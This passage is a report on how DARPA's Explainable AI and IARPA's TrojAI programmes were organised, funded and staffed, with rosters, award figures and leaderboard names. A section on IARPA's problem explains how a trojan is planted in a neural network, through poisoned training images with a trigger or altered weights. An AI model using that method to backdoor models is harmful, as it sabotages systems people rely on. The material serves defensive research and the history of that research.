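# Performer teams and management of DARPA's Explainable AI and IARPA's TrojAI programmes

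## What were the two programmes, and what do performers, programme managers and evaluators do?

Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Explainable AI, or XAI) and Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) were United States government research programmes. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran Explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, paying university and company teams to build machine-learning systems that could explain their decisions to users. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) began TrojAI in 2020, paying teams to find sabotage hidden inside trained AI models and, later, to remove it. In each programme, an agency official set the problem, outside organisations competed for funding to work on it, and a separate group of laboratories tested what they built.

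### The agencies

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the programme, describes the agency's mission as keeping the US military technologically superior and preventing technological surprise, by sponsoring research that turns basic discoveries into something usable. The agency has long worked this way. DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020) traces the network that led to the internet to work that one programme manager, J. C. R. Licklider, began in the 1960s, when the agency was called ARPA. The network's first signal, in October 1969, ran between two outside institutions, UCLA and the Stanford Research Institute.

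IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Its job is similar to DARPA's, and FedScoop calls it the intelligence community's research arm. It still operates, and *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) describes its latest effort to buy new technology faster. For TrojAI, IARPA worked through the Army. The *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (U.S. Army Research Office, 2019) invited proposals on behalf of IARPA and the Army Research Office, and an Army contracting office had the authority to make the awards.

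### From an idea to a contract

A programme manager is an agency official on a fixed term who designs a programme, helps choose its teams and can later redirect or end their work. According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), DARPA formulated Explainable AI in 2015, two years before the research began.

The manager then presents the plan to possible bidders at a proposers' day. The slides for DARPA's event, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), covered the goals, tests and schedule, and described the kind of team bidders should form. DARPA expected eight to twelve teams to build explainable systems, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, and wanted each team to combine a machine-learning group with a group in human-computer interaction. It expected one further team, probably from universities, to work on the psychology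 of explanation.

The formal call is a broad agency announcement, which states a programme's goals and terms and lets bidders propose their own approach. An agency may circulate a draft first, as IARPA did with TrojAI. Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019) reports that the programme first became public in December 2018 and that industry had since commented on it.

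DARPA's announcement divided Explainable AI into two technical areas, for which teams bid separately. One was for the systems that would learn and explain, and the other was for psychological models of what makes an explanation work. TrojAI had no technical areas, and the Army Research Office planned to put all the winning bidders into a single "performer team" that would hold weekly calls, publish its code and share results.

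Both agencies asked for a short outline before a full proposal. DARPA's abstract was optional, and a bidder whose abstract received an unfavourable reply could still submit a full proposal. The Army Research Office required a six-page concept paper and accepted full proposals only from bidders it invited. It scheduled ten days, from 31 May to 10 June 2019, to choose among the papers. It also promised to send every invited bidder the others' contact details and concept papers, without the budgets, so that groups could team up before the July deadline.

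The selection criteria also differed. On paper, DARPA was choosing a range of self-contained teams, whereas IARPA was choosing groups to form a single team. DARPA ranked scientific and technical merit first, including the proposed team's expertise, then relevance to its mission, then the realism of the costs. It did not score proposals against each other, because each bidder was proposing different work. For TrojAI, the U.S. Army Research Office meant to choose awardees by how well their contributions fitted together, so a group could win with a supporting tool that did not itself detect trojans.

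After the awards, the teams attend a kick-off meeting and then work through one or more phases. Explainable AI had two phases. DARPA planned 18 months for the teams to demonstrate their systems on test problems of their own choosing, followed by 30 months of evaluation on common problems. TrojAI was planned to last 24 months, with stages of rising difficulty. The first year was firm, but the second was an option that the Army Research Office would fund only if performance was satisfactory and money was available. DARPA also kept the right to fund proposals in increments. These terms, together with regular site visits and progress reports, give a programme manager influence long after the teams are selected. At the end, the teams hand over software and reports, and the agency decides whether to extend the work, pass it on to a user or stop.

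### Who does what

A performer is an organisation paid under a programme to do the research. Performers often bid in groups. The prime contractor holds the contract with the government and is responsible for all the work, while subcontractors, many of them universities, work under it. A list of primes can therefore leave out many of the organisations that did the research. IARPA's programme page, *TrojAI*, lists four prime performers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, includes performers from eleven companies, institutes and universities among its authors.

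The test and evaluation team builds the tests and scores the results. The Naval Research Laboratory did this for Explainable AI. For TrojAI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. DARPA announced that the government would supply the evaluator, rather than opening the role to bids. Its rules also barred government laboratories from bidding as researchers unless they could show that the private sector could not do the work. Government laboratories are well suited to evaluation because they have technical staff and seldom compete with the performers, though DARPA did not give this as its reason.

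The evaluators' role in both programmes included designing the tests as well as scoring them. DARPA wanted its evaluator to spend the first phase working with the developers to define common problems and measures for the second. In TrojAI, the evaluators trained the sabotaged models that the performers had to catch, so a detector's score depends on the kinds of sabotage the evaluators chose as well as on the skill of the team that built it.

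Contractors for scientific, engineering and technical assistance (SETA) also advise programme managers and help run programmes. DARPA could also use support contractors to help review proposals. Such a firm might favour its own research or see a rival's plans, so DARPA did not let contractors provide support while also being performers unless the agency's director approved. Bidders had to disclose any such support contract held by any member of their team. Advisers can play a substantial part in a programme. TrojAI's final report lists someone with the title "Technical SETA" as its second author, straight after the programme manager.

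### DARPA's problem: when to trust a learned system

Early AI systems mostly reasoned in logical steps, using symbols that people could more or less read, and could print out those steps as a rough explanation. But they were expensive to build and failed easily in cases their makers had not foreseen. Machine learning worked better because systems could form their own internal representations of the world from data, but people usually can't read those representations. DARPA saw a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Deep neural networks tended to be the most accurate models and the hardest to explain, while decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, were easy to follow but less accurate.

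The programme was meant to help end users, who have to act on a system's output but did not build the system. One of DARPA's examples was an intelligence analyst. An algorithm searches a large body of data and recommends items to investigate, many of them false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which deserve more time. Another was the test operator of an autonomous vehicle, who must judge which future missions it can handle. Gunning listed the questions such a user would want to ask, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

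DARPA's stated aim was for users to "appropriately trust" these systems, so a good explanation would raise trust where the system is reliable and lower it where it is not. An explanation that made the analyst accept every recommendation would be a failure, since some recommendations are wrong. Success was therefore hard to measure. A computer can check how often a classifier is right, but Gunning and Aha argued in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the value of an explanation depends on how much it helps a person, which has to be tested with psychological experiments. For this reason, DARPA included a technical area for psychology and required teams that knew about users as well as algorithms.

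### IARPA's problem: whether a finished model hides a trojan

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The Army Research Office gave the example of a neural network being trained to read traffic signs for a self-driving car. An attacker who can reach the training data adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled as a speed limit sign. The network learns to recognise ordinary stop signs correctly, but to read a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. Nobody notices during testing, because the test pictures contain no yellow squares. The attacker later puts a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign, and the car doesn't stop.

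The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the model will misbehave early and arouse suspicion. Ideally, the attacker also controls when the trigger appears. Some triggers don't require tampering with the scene. In a military example from IARPA, a model that separates soldiers from civilians by their clothing could learn to treat anyone with a particular patch as a civilian. An attacker with access to the finished model can achieve the same effect without the training data by altering the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

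The Army Research Office considered the obvious defence, guarding the training data, impractical for modern AI, because data sets had become too large to clean or monitor and because many developers adapt a model that somebody else has published to their own task. A trojan can survive that adaptation, and the buyer of a model may never see the training data. TrojAI therefore began at the last point where a check is possible, when the buyer has the complete model and must decide whether to use it. The performers had to write software that took in a model, sometimes with a few clean examples of its inputs, and returned the probability that it contained a trojan.

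Trojans are hard to detect because models without them also make mistakes. A badly trained network may confuse two signs without any attack. Adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause errors, can also fool a network that nobody has tampered with. A patch on a picture can do this, much as a trigger does. Reese and colleagues report that such false alarms were a problem throughout the programme, although the evaluators tried to limit them by training accurate and robust models.

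DARPA wanted explanations that would help a person reach a judgement. For TrojAI, however, the U.S. Army Research Office ruled out any detector that explained a model to a human inspector and left the verdict to the inspector, because the evaluators were to run the software with nobody involved. Performers could still use explanation methods while developing a detector. A machine could score TrojAI entries in bulk against right answers, which Explainable AI systems lacked, and this difference largely explains why the two agencies needed different evaluators.

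### Dates

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DARPA formulates Explainable AI | Gunning and colleagues |
| 10 August 2016 | DARPA posts the announcement for Explainable AI | DARPA |
| 11 August 2016 | DARPA holds its proposers' day | Gunning |
| May 2017 | Explainable AI begins | Gunning and Aha |
| 26 February 2019 | IARPA holds the proposers' day for TrojAI | IARPA |
| 2 May 2019 | The Army Research Office issues the TrojAI announcement | U.S. Army Research Office |
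| 2020 | TrojAI begins | Reese and colleagues |
| 2021 | Explainable AI ends | Gunning and colleagues |
| 2022 | IARPA extends TrojAI to more kinds of AI and to the removal of trojans | Reese and colleagues |
| 23 January 2026 | IARPA's final report on TrojAI | Reese and colleagues |

TrojAI's research most likely stopped around the end of 2024, about a year before the date on its final report. Its latest test set is labelled December 2024. Reese and colleagues describe four years of challenge rounds, which fits a start in 2020, and say the programme had concluded before the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was released in January 2025. IARPA's *TrojAI SlickSheet* (2024), a fact sheet from that November, still described the testing as something to come, but this is weak evidence of a later end because IARPA's web page has kept the same wording beside a link to the final report. Some contracts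 may have continued while the teams wrote up their work, but the experiments date from 2024 or earlier, before later reasoning models and AI agents.

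## Who won the awards in DARPA's Explainable AI programme?

DARPA funded twelve teams in 2017. Eleven set out to build explainable learners, systems that learn from data and explain their decisions to a user. The twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), worked on the psychology of explanation. Universities led seven of the teams, and most of the subcontractors were also universities.

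### The twelve teams

The table follows the roster DARPA presented in November 2017, six months after research began. Each learner team could work on data analysis, autonomy or both. Data analysis meant classifying events in video, text and other media, as software for intelligence analysts might. Autonomy meant learning to control a simulated vehicle or other agent, mainly through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards.

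| Lead organisation | Principal investigator | Subcontractors | Problem area | Planned approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Trevor Darrell | Boston University; University of Amsterdam; Kitware | Both | Train extra neural networks to explain the first, and fit explanations to the user's beliefs |
| Charles River Analytics | Brian Ruttenberg | University of Massachusetts Amherst; Brown University; Roth Cognitive Engineering | Both | Experiment on a trained model to find what causes its outputs, and tell the user as a narrative |
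| University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Song-Chun Zhu | Oregon State University; Michigan State University | Both | Combine neural networks with logic and with graphs that break a scene or task into parts |
| Oregon State University | Alan Fern | None | Autonomy | Mix hand-written programs with learned decisions, for test pilots to inspect |
| PARC (Palo Alto Research Center) | Mark Stefik | Carnegie Mellon University; University of Edinburgh; University of Michigan; US Military Academy, West Point | Autonomy | Use a model of human thinking to make a drone's learned behaviour clear to its operator |
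| Carnegie Mellon University | Geoff Gordon | Stanford University | Autonomy | Develop forms of reinforcement learning that people can follow and question |
| SRI International | Giedrius Burachas and Mohamed Amer | University of Toronto; University of Guelph; University of California, San Diego | Data analysis | Answer questions about pictures and films, and show the evidence for each answer |
| Raytheon BBN | William Ferguson | Georgia Tech; MIT; University of Texas at Austin | Data analysis | Match artificial neurons to concepts, and use them to argue for answers about images |
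| University of Texas at Dallas | Vibhav Gogate | UCLA; Texas A&M University; Indian Institute of Technology Delhi | Data analysis | Recognise activities with probabilistic logic models that users can correct |
| Texas A&M University | Xia Hu | Washington State University | Data analysis | Train a simple model to mimic a deep one, and display its reasoning in interactive graphics |
| Rutgers University | Patrick Shafto | None | Data analysis | Pick the training examples that best teach a person what the model has inferred |
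| IHMC | Robert Hoffman | MacroCognition; Michigan Technological University | Psychology of explanation | Review theories of explanation, and build a computational model of how people come to understand an AI system |

By the summer of 2019, no team had left or merged. Gunning and Aha list the same twelve leads, with three learner teams still working on both problem areas, three on autonomy alone and five on data analysis alone. Zico Kolter, a member of the Carnegie Mellon team since 2017, had replaced Geoff Gordon as its named principal investigator. Stanford may also have left that team, since Gunning and Aha do not mention it but name university partners for every other team that had them. They list PARC's military partner as the Army Cyber Institute, which is at West Point, so probably only the label had changed.

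Several teams also changed their test problems but stayed in the same problem area. Berkeley had planned to use ArduPilot, a drone simulator that DARPA had suggested to bidders. By 2019 it had moved to simulated driving and the strategy game StarCraft II, and PARC was the only team still using ArduPilot. Charles River Analytics had listed Minecraft and StarCraft, but first demonstrated its method for autonomy on the Atari game Amidar. SRI expanded its project's name to include generative adversarial networks, which learn about data by producing imitations of it. It had planned to use these networks from the start.

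Most of the data-analysis teams likewise chose public material with little connection to intelligence work. The UT Dallas team, for example, used videos of people cooking and working in a biology laboratory. DARPA had let the developers choose their first-phase problems, and public data and games made it easy for academics to compare and publish results. This may explain why so few of the programme's first tests resembled the jobs of the analysts and drone operators whose needs DARPA had used to justify it.

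### Universities, contractors and laboratories

The two defence contractors among the leads were Raytheon BBN, a research arm of the weapons maker Raytheon, and Charles River Analytics, a smaller research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Three leads were laboratories: SRI International and IHMC, which are independent non-profit institutes, and PARC, which belonged to Xerox. No large technology company, such as Google or Microsoft, led a team or worked as a subcontractor.

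| Type of organisation | Team leads | All organisations, each counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian university | 7 | 24 |
| Defence contractor or other company | 2 | 5 |
| Independent or corporate laboratory | 3 | 3 |
| Military academy | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 33 |

Universities made up 58% of the leads and 73% of all the organisations, including subcontractors. Every team had at least one university. The companies and laboratories relied heavily on academic partners. Berkeley was the only university lead to bring in a company, the software firm Kitware. Carnegie Mellon, Oregon State, Texas A&M and UCLA each led one team and worked as a subcontractor on another.

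These totals leave out Middlesex University in London and an Air Force school, whose staff DARPA listed on the IHMC team without naming either institution as a partner. They include Roth Cognitive Engineering because Charles River Analytics announced it as a team member. Five of the universities were outside the United States, in the Netherlands, Britain, Canada and India. DARPA allowed foreign participants if they complied with export controls and security rules.

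Contractor-led teams also differed in how many of their named researchers came from companies. DARPA listed five senior researchers for the Raytheon BBN team. Four were university professors, and the fifth, William Ferguson of Raytheon BBN, led the project. On the Charles River team, six of the eight named researchers came from companies. Across all twelve teams, about seven in ten of the named researchers worked at universities, close to the universities' share of the organisations.

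Counting people or organisations doesn't show who did the most work, because a university with one professor on a team counts as much as the company that runs it. The Charles River team is the only one with a public funding split that gives some idea of the difference. David Jensen's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst received $1.4 million over four years, according to The Robot Report, which is less than a fifth of Charles River's $8 million contract. Most of the organisations were universities, and most of the named researchers worked at them, but on five teams the universities worked on a project that another institution controlled.

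West Point's place on the PARC team is unusual because DARPA applied its limits on government bidders to military colleges and required proof of their legal authority to compete. The roster lists Robert Thomson of West Point as a researcher on the team's explainable model, alongside two specialists in human cognition from Carnegie Mellon. DARPA did not publish the justification for including him.

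### How DARPA's call shaped the field

The 2016 announcement favoured groups that could cover several disciplines. Each proposal had to address one of the two technical areas, but an organisation could submit separate proposals for both.

In the first area, explainable learners, DARPA asked every bidder to describe:

- a problem area, with a specific test problem for the first phase
- an explainable model, including how it would learn and what data and human help it needed
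- an explanation interface, with examples of what a user would see
- the capabilities the team expected to add in each phase
- a plan for testing both the model's performance and the effect of its explanations on users

Reviewers judged all five under scientific and technical merit, DARPA's most important criterion. A machine-learning group with a clever method but no interface or user tests would therefore have had a weak bid. Specialists in human-computer interaction also had little chance on their own. DARPA accepted that a good interface might make existing models easier to understand, but it mainly wanted new kinds of machine learning. It excluded research on related subjects, such as modelling users or interactive machine learning, unless the work served explanation.

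The winners met these demands in different ways. Oregon State relied on eight of its own computer scientists, who covered machine learning, programming languages, natural language and human-computer interaction. Charles River brought in Roth Cognitive Engineering, a firm that studies how people work with complex systems. Rutgers had no partner and only two named researchers, but its method began from models of how people learn, so psychology was part of the algorithm. Eric Ragan, a visualisation researcher at Texas A&M, was on both his own university's team and the UT Dallas team, which may mean that suitable people were scarce.

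Bidders had twelve weeks, from 10 August to 1 November 2016, to form a team and write a technical and management plan of up to 31 pages. The short deadline probably helped groups whose members already knew each other. For example, Trevor Darrell, who led the Berkeley team, and Zeynep Akata, his collaborator at the University of Amsterdam, had written a paper together that year on generating explanations for image classifiers.

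DARPA had cited that paper in the announcement as an example of promising work, along with work by other winners. David Jensen, of the Charles River team, had co-written a cited paper on learning causal relationships. Song-Chun Zhu and Sinisa Todorovic, both on the UCLA team, had published cited work on stochastic grammars, which are probabilistic rules for how parts combine into a whole. DARPA's main example of an explanation interface came from a group that included Margaret Burnett and Weng-Keen Wong, both on the Oregon State team.

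At least four of the eleven learner teams included someone whose earlier research had helped DARPA define the problem. This overlap suggests that DARPA's reading of the field before the competition influenced the result, though the agency need not have chosen its winners in advance. Few groups worked on explanation in 2016, and the strongest were likely both to appear in DARPA's references and to bid well. Other researchers DARPA cited are not on the roster, including Marco Ribeiro, whose group had developed a widely noticed way of explaining any classifier from its inputs and outputs, and Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist who had studied the nature of explanation. Whether they bid is not public.

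DARPA had also said that it wanted variety, so that future developers could choose between different balances of accuracy and explainability. It suggested three broad strategies:

- **Deep explanation** alters a neural network so that its internal features are easier to describe, or trains a second network to explain the first. Berkeley, SRI and Raytheon BBN mainly took this route.
- **Interpretable models** have a structure that people can follow from the beginning. UT Dallas proposed models of this kind that did not depend on deep learning.
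- **Model induction** treats a finished system as something to experiment on, and infers a simpler account of how it behaves. Charles River planned to do this with causes, and Rutgers with examples.

Other teams combined strategies. UCLA joined neural networks to more readable structures, and Texas A&M planned to use a deep model for prediction and a simpler one for explanation. DARPA had invited such combinations, as well as ideas outside the three strategies. As a result, the eleven learner projects overlapped little, which suited a search for options but made the teams harder to compare.

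Psychology had its own technical area, so psychologists did not have to compete with machine-learning groups for the same awards. The winner had to summarise existing theories, advise both the developers and the evaluator, and build a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work. DARPA chose IHMC, with Michigan Tech and the consultancy MacroCognition as partners, although it had expected a university-led team. They planned to extend research on naturalistic decision making, the study of how people make decisions in real working conditions, to cover explanation.

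Some learner teams had their own expertise in psychology, so they did not have to rely on IHMC alone for ideas about how people understand machines. PARC's team included John Anderson and Christian Lebiere of Carnegie Mellon, and it planned to use ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, as a layer between the drone's neural networks and its operator.

### Contracts and cooperative agreements, but no grants

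DARPA offered three kinds of award: procurement contracts, which buy research for the government's use; cooperative agreements, which support research in which the agency expects to be closely involved; and "other transactions", which are more flexible agreements outside most procurement rules. It ruled out grants, which US agencies normally use when they expect little involvement in the work. DARPA said the choice of award would depend partly on how much it and the recipient needed to interact, and the government's contracting officer made the final decision.

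This arrangement gave DARPA more control than a typical university grant would have. Teams had to deliver working software with its source code and report on progress and problems every month. DARPA also wanted at least government purpose rights, which let an agency use the software and share it for government work, and it strongly encouraged open-source terms. This might have put off companies hoping to sell their software, though there is no direct evidence that any stayed away for this reason.

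Academics had less reason to object, because DARPA expected the work to count as fundamental research and did not plan to restrict publication. If a company's part was restricted, a university working under it could still be exempt, provided the company explained why the university's part was fundamental research. That made it easier for universities to join teams led by contractors. DARPA also did not require bidders to contribute their own money.

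Universities often called their awards "grants". Michigan Tech and Oregon State both did, although DARPA had said it would award no grants. They probably used the word loosely to mean research funding, so their announcements are not good evidence of the awards' legal form. Charles River's award was a contract, and it is the only one whose form is clear.

### What the teams received

Award figures are public for three of the twelve lead organisations. The most precise is in *Charles River Analytics to Provide Artificial Intelligence*, a contract notice from AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association. Charles River won $8,005,056 for work due to be complete by 3 May 2021. The contract was cost-plus-fixed-fee, meaning the government pays the allowable costs plus a set sum as profit. The Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, handled the contract and committed $1,305,372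 at the start, about 16% of the total.

The notice also states that the government had received 62 offers. If that number covers every full proposal under the announcement, about one in five won. The notice does not break the number down by technical area, and success rates may have differed between learner teams and psychology teams.

Charles River's contract is easier to trace than the others because the Pentagon publishes a daily list of contracts worth $7 million or more. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $7 Million and Above* (2017) includes it. Smaller awards are not normally listed.

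Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* puts the university's award at $7.1 million over four years, although an early report gave $6.5 million. DARPA may have added money later, or the two figures may cover different things. The higher figure works out to almost $1.8 million a year, compared with about $2 million for Charles River. Both amounts are near the top of DARPA's expected range of $800,000 to $2 million a year.

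The Texas A&M figure is much lower. Campus Technology's *Texas A&M Lands $1.6 Million to Study Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017) reports an award that would come to $400,000 a year over the full programme, half of DARPA's lower figure. The amount may cover only the first phase, or only the university's share and not Washington State's. If it covers the whole project, DARPA funded its learner teams very unequally, and a comparison of their results would have to account for the difference in funding.

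The only public award figure for the psychology work is for one subcontractor. Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017) gives $808,450 over four years, or about $200,000 a year, for work on theories and a computational model of explanation. IHMC's total must have been larger, but DARPA's roster and budget documents do not give award amounts for IHMC, Berkeley, UCLA, PARC, Carnegie Mellon, SRI, Raytheon BBN, UT Dallas or Rutgers. No public figures for these leads have been found elsewhere.

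### The programme's budget

DARPA's yearly budget requests to Congress give a better idea of the total. The table combines DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (research, development, test and evaluation) from February 2018 with the one from March 2019. US fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | February 2018 document | March 2019 document |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.090 million | Not covered |
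| 2018 | $18.446 million | $17.446 million |
| 2019 | $22.000 million (request) | $18.830 million |
| 2020 | Not covered | $26.050 million (request) |

The latest figures for each year add up to about $73.4 million, but this is only a rough guide to the programme's cost. The 2020 figure is a request rather than money spent, and the documents do not cover fiscal 2021, when the programme ended. The total also leaves out earlier money, including the first $1.3 million for Charles River. That came from fiscal 2016 funds, which the Pentagon could still use in 2017 because its research money normally stays available for two years.

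At the rates DARPA told bidders it expected to pay, eleven learner teams would cost between $8.8 million and $22 million a year. The budget figures for 2017 to 2019 fall within that range. The 2020 request was higher, which DARPA attributed to continued development, faster integration of the techniques into working systems and expanded testing. The budget documents do not divide the money between the performers, the evaluator and other costs, so they do not show how much more DARPA spent on building explanations than on testing whether they helped people.

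## Who won the awards in IARPA's TrojAI programme?

TrojAI's four prime performers were the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the government contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. No university held a prime award, but university groups inside three of the four teams supplied most of the named researchers. In Explainable AI, seven of the twelve leads were universities.

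### The prime contractors

Arm Inc. is part of a British company that designs processors, including those in most mobile phones, for other firms to build. It was an unusual winner because it sells mainly to other companies, whereas the other three primes depend heavily on government money. How much of the research Arm did itself is unclear. The programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, has nine authors from the Arm team, of whom only Casey Battaglino worked for Arm. The report's list of publications includes one paper under Arm's own name, on an "architectural immune system", which the company had not yet submitted to a journal or conference.

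ICSI is an independent non-profit institute in Berkeley, California, with close ties to the University of California campus there. Its team was the smallest, with two authors, Ben Erichson and Michael Mahoney, and no named subcontractor. The university, where Mahoney is also a professor, probably gave the team some help. The publication list includes two Berkeley technical reports from 2021 on backdoored neural networks, by D. Carrano and C. Yang.

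Peraton works mainly for US defence, intelligence and other government agencies. Its research arm, Peraton Labs, did the TrojAI work. Rauf Izmailov is the company's only author on the final report, but the company's group was probably larger, because he published several TrojAI papers at a military communications conference with co-authors who are not listed on the report. Peraton's *The IC Is Reining In Trojan AI Intruders* (2025) credits the laboratory with designing and refining methods to detect and neutralise backdoors, but does not explain how it divided the work with its partner universities.

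SRI International is the only organisation that led a team in both programmes, though with different people in charge. Giedrius Burachas and Mohamed Amer led its Explainable AI project, while SRI's authors on the TrojAI report are Susmit Jha, Xiao Lin and Manoj Acharya. SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* lists "Strategic Resources Inc." as one of four lead teams. This is a mistake for SRI, since the other three match IARPA's list of four.

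### How Perspecta became Peraton

Many TrojAI records refer to the Peraton team by its earlier name, Perspecta. On 24 September 2020, the contractor Perspecta announced that its research arm, Perspecta Labs, had won a TrojAI award, and the notice is still on Peraton Labs' website. Peraton bought Perspecta in 2021, and Perspecta Labs became Peraton Labs. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army asks Perspecta Labs for autonomous cyber defenses to tactical networks* (2020) gives Perspecta Labs' location as Basking Ridge, New Jersey, and its former name as Vencore Labs.

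IARPA's list uses the new name, but the leaderboard kept the old one. A test round in August 2024, about three years after the purchase, still included detectors labelled "Perspecta". Someone comparing the two could conclude that Peraton had replaced Perspecta, when the same laboratory had worked on the programme throughout.

The 2020 notice is also the clearest public evidence of when any prime won its award. The U.S. Army Research Office had planned to choose the winners on 1 September 2019, more than a year before the notice. The first challenge round dates from June 2020, and Perspecta's team entered the round labelled August 2020, so the team had probably started work before the company announced the award.

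### The universities under each prime

The final report's author list gives the best guide to who worked with whom.

| Prime | Universities | Authors from the prime | Authors from universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | University of California, San Diego; University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) | 1 | 8 |
| ICSI | None named | 2 | 0 |
| Peraton | Purdue University; Rutgers University, later the University of Massachusetts; Indiana University Bloomington | 1 | 10 |
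| SRI International | Boston University; Stony Brook University | 3 | 8 |
| Total | | 7 | 26 |

Almost four in five of the 33 performer authors on the end-of-programme report came from universities. Purdue, Indiana and Massachusetts supplied ten of the eleven people on Peraton's team. These figures are only a rough guide to who did the research, because the programme was long and the author list leaves out some people who worked on it earlier. Karan Sikka, for example, wrote several of SRI's early TrojAI papers with Jha but is not listed.

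Other evidence supports most of these links. Boston University's *IARPA TrojAI Phase 2* (2022) describes a team of its own group, SRI and Stony Brook. San Diego and Indiana entered the leaderboard under names that joined them to Arm and Perspecta. The report's "Univ. of Maryland Baltimore Campus" could be confused with the University of Maryland, Baltimore, a different institution, but it refers to UMBC, where the group's leader, Tim Oates, works.

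Rutgers is missing from the author list but appears in the team name Perspecta-PurdueRutgers because Shiqing Ma, who wrote many papers with Purdue's Xiangyu Zhang, moved from Rutgers to the University of Massachusetts Amherst during the programme. Ma's group remained Purdue's partner after the move. The final report has a section on the "Purdue-UMass performers", but the evaluators still used the Rutgers name for entries to a round in March 2024.

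The Army Research Office had hoped for experts in deep learning, cybersecurity, data mining and methods for explaining or reverse-engineering models. Among the university groups, Farinaz Koushanfar's in San Diego worked on specialised hardware as well as algorithms. Chao Chen at Stony Brook used topology, the mathematics of shape and connection. Wenchao Li's group in Boston studied how to repair neural networks with mathematical guarantees.

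There may have been other subcontractors. The report's publication list includes four papers on trojans in models of computer code by Aftab Hussain and colleagues at the University of Houston. Three of them have no co-author from a known performer, so TrojAI probably paid for at least part of the work. The list also includes a paper on code summarisation by Toufique Ahmed, Premkumar Devanbu and colleagues, who were based largely at the University of California, Davis. It does not identify a prime contractor for either group, so neither can be confirmed as a subcontractor. Most of the other outside researchers on the list wrote papers with a known performer, which academics often do without sharing a contract.

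Counting Rutgers, twelve organisations are known to have been performers in TrojAI, and five of them had also worked on Explainable AI: SRI, San Diego, Boston University, Rutgers and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. San Diego had been SRI's partner in the earlier programme but joined Arm's team for TrojAI. The overlap is limited evidence that knowledge passed between the programmes, since the leading researchers at SRI, Rutgers and Massachusetts were different. At Rutgers and Massachusetts, Patrick Shafto and David Jensen had worked on explanation, whereas Ma worked on trojans.

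### What the leaderboard names mean

Teams submitted their detectors to a public leaderboard run by NIST, the programme's main evaluator. A prime contractor could appear there under several names, usually one for each university group. The table gives the likely owner of each name and examples of the rounds it entered.

| Leaderboard name | Prime | Group | Rounds include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta | Peraton | Probably the company's own researchers | August 2022, August 2024 |
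| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Peraton | Purdue and Rutgers, later Purdue and Massachusetts | August 2020, March 2024 |
| Perspecta-IUB | Peraton | Indiana University Bloomington | September 2021, November 2023 |
| PL-GIFT | Probably Peraton | Unknown | May 2021, August 2023 |
| ARM | Arm | Probably the company's own researchers | December 2022 |
| ARM-UCSD | Arm | University of California, San Diego | December 2020, December 2022 |
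| ARM-UMBC | Arm | UMBC | Date unclear |
| UMBCb | Probably Arm | UMBC | August 2022 |
| ICSI-1 | ICSI | ICSI | September 2021, January 2022 |
| ICSI-2 | ICSI | ICSI | August 2022, November 2023 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | SRI | Probably SRI's own researchers | August 2020, November 2023 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU | SRI | Stony Brook University | February 2021, August 2024 |
| TrinitySRITrojAI-BostonU | SRI | Boston University | August 2022, December 2022 |
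| Cassandra-XF, IceTorch, trojaicy | Unknown | Unknown | Date unclear |

SRI called its TrojAI work "Trinity". Ecosyste.ms' index entry for the public code repository, *trinity-trojai*, describes the contents as software that the SRI team developed for the programme. SRI released the software under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the code. IARPA gave this licence as its example of the terms it wanted.

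PL-GIFT is harder to identify. "PL" fits both Perspecta Labs and Peraton Labs, and no other prime contractor has those initials, but the meaning of "GIFT" is unclear. PL-GIFT and Perspecta both submitted detectors to the same rounds in 2022, so PL-GIFT was not simply another name for the company's main entry.

The numbers in ICSI's names are also unexplained. ICSI-1 appears in rounds from 2021 and January 2022, and ICSI-2 in rounds from August 2022 onwards. The change came at about the time IARPA extended the programme, so the numbers may refer to its two phases, but they could also refer to two groups or methods.

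The teams behind the leaderboard names Cassandra-XF, IceTorch and trojaicy are unknown. IARPA let researchers outside the programme enter the leaderboard, so these names may not belong to any of the prime contractors. NIST required each team to register a contact at its institution, so the evaluators should know who was responsible. The first syllable of IceTorch resembles ICSI, but that is not enough evidence to connect them.

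A search for a team's name may also miss some mentions, because the final report sometimes has "PerdueRutgers" for "PurdueRutgers" and, in one place, "ARM-USCD" for "ARM-UCSD".

### Four awards, but many more entrants

A round could have many more entrants than there were awards. In December 2022, one round tested whether detectors could find trojans in models that screen PDF files for malware. Entrants under ten leaderboard names produced detectors good enough for the evaluators' later analysis, and all ten names can be linked, at least tentatively, to the four primes.

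| Prime | Names | Detectors in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Peraton, including PL-GIFT | 4 | 49 |
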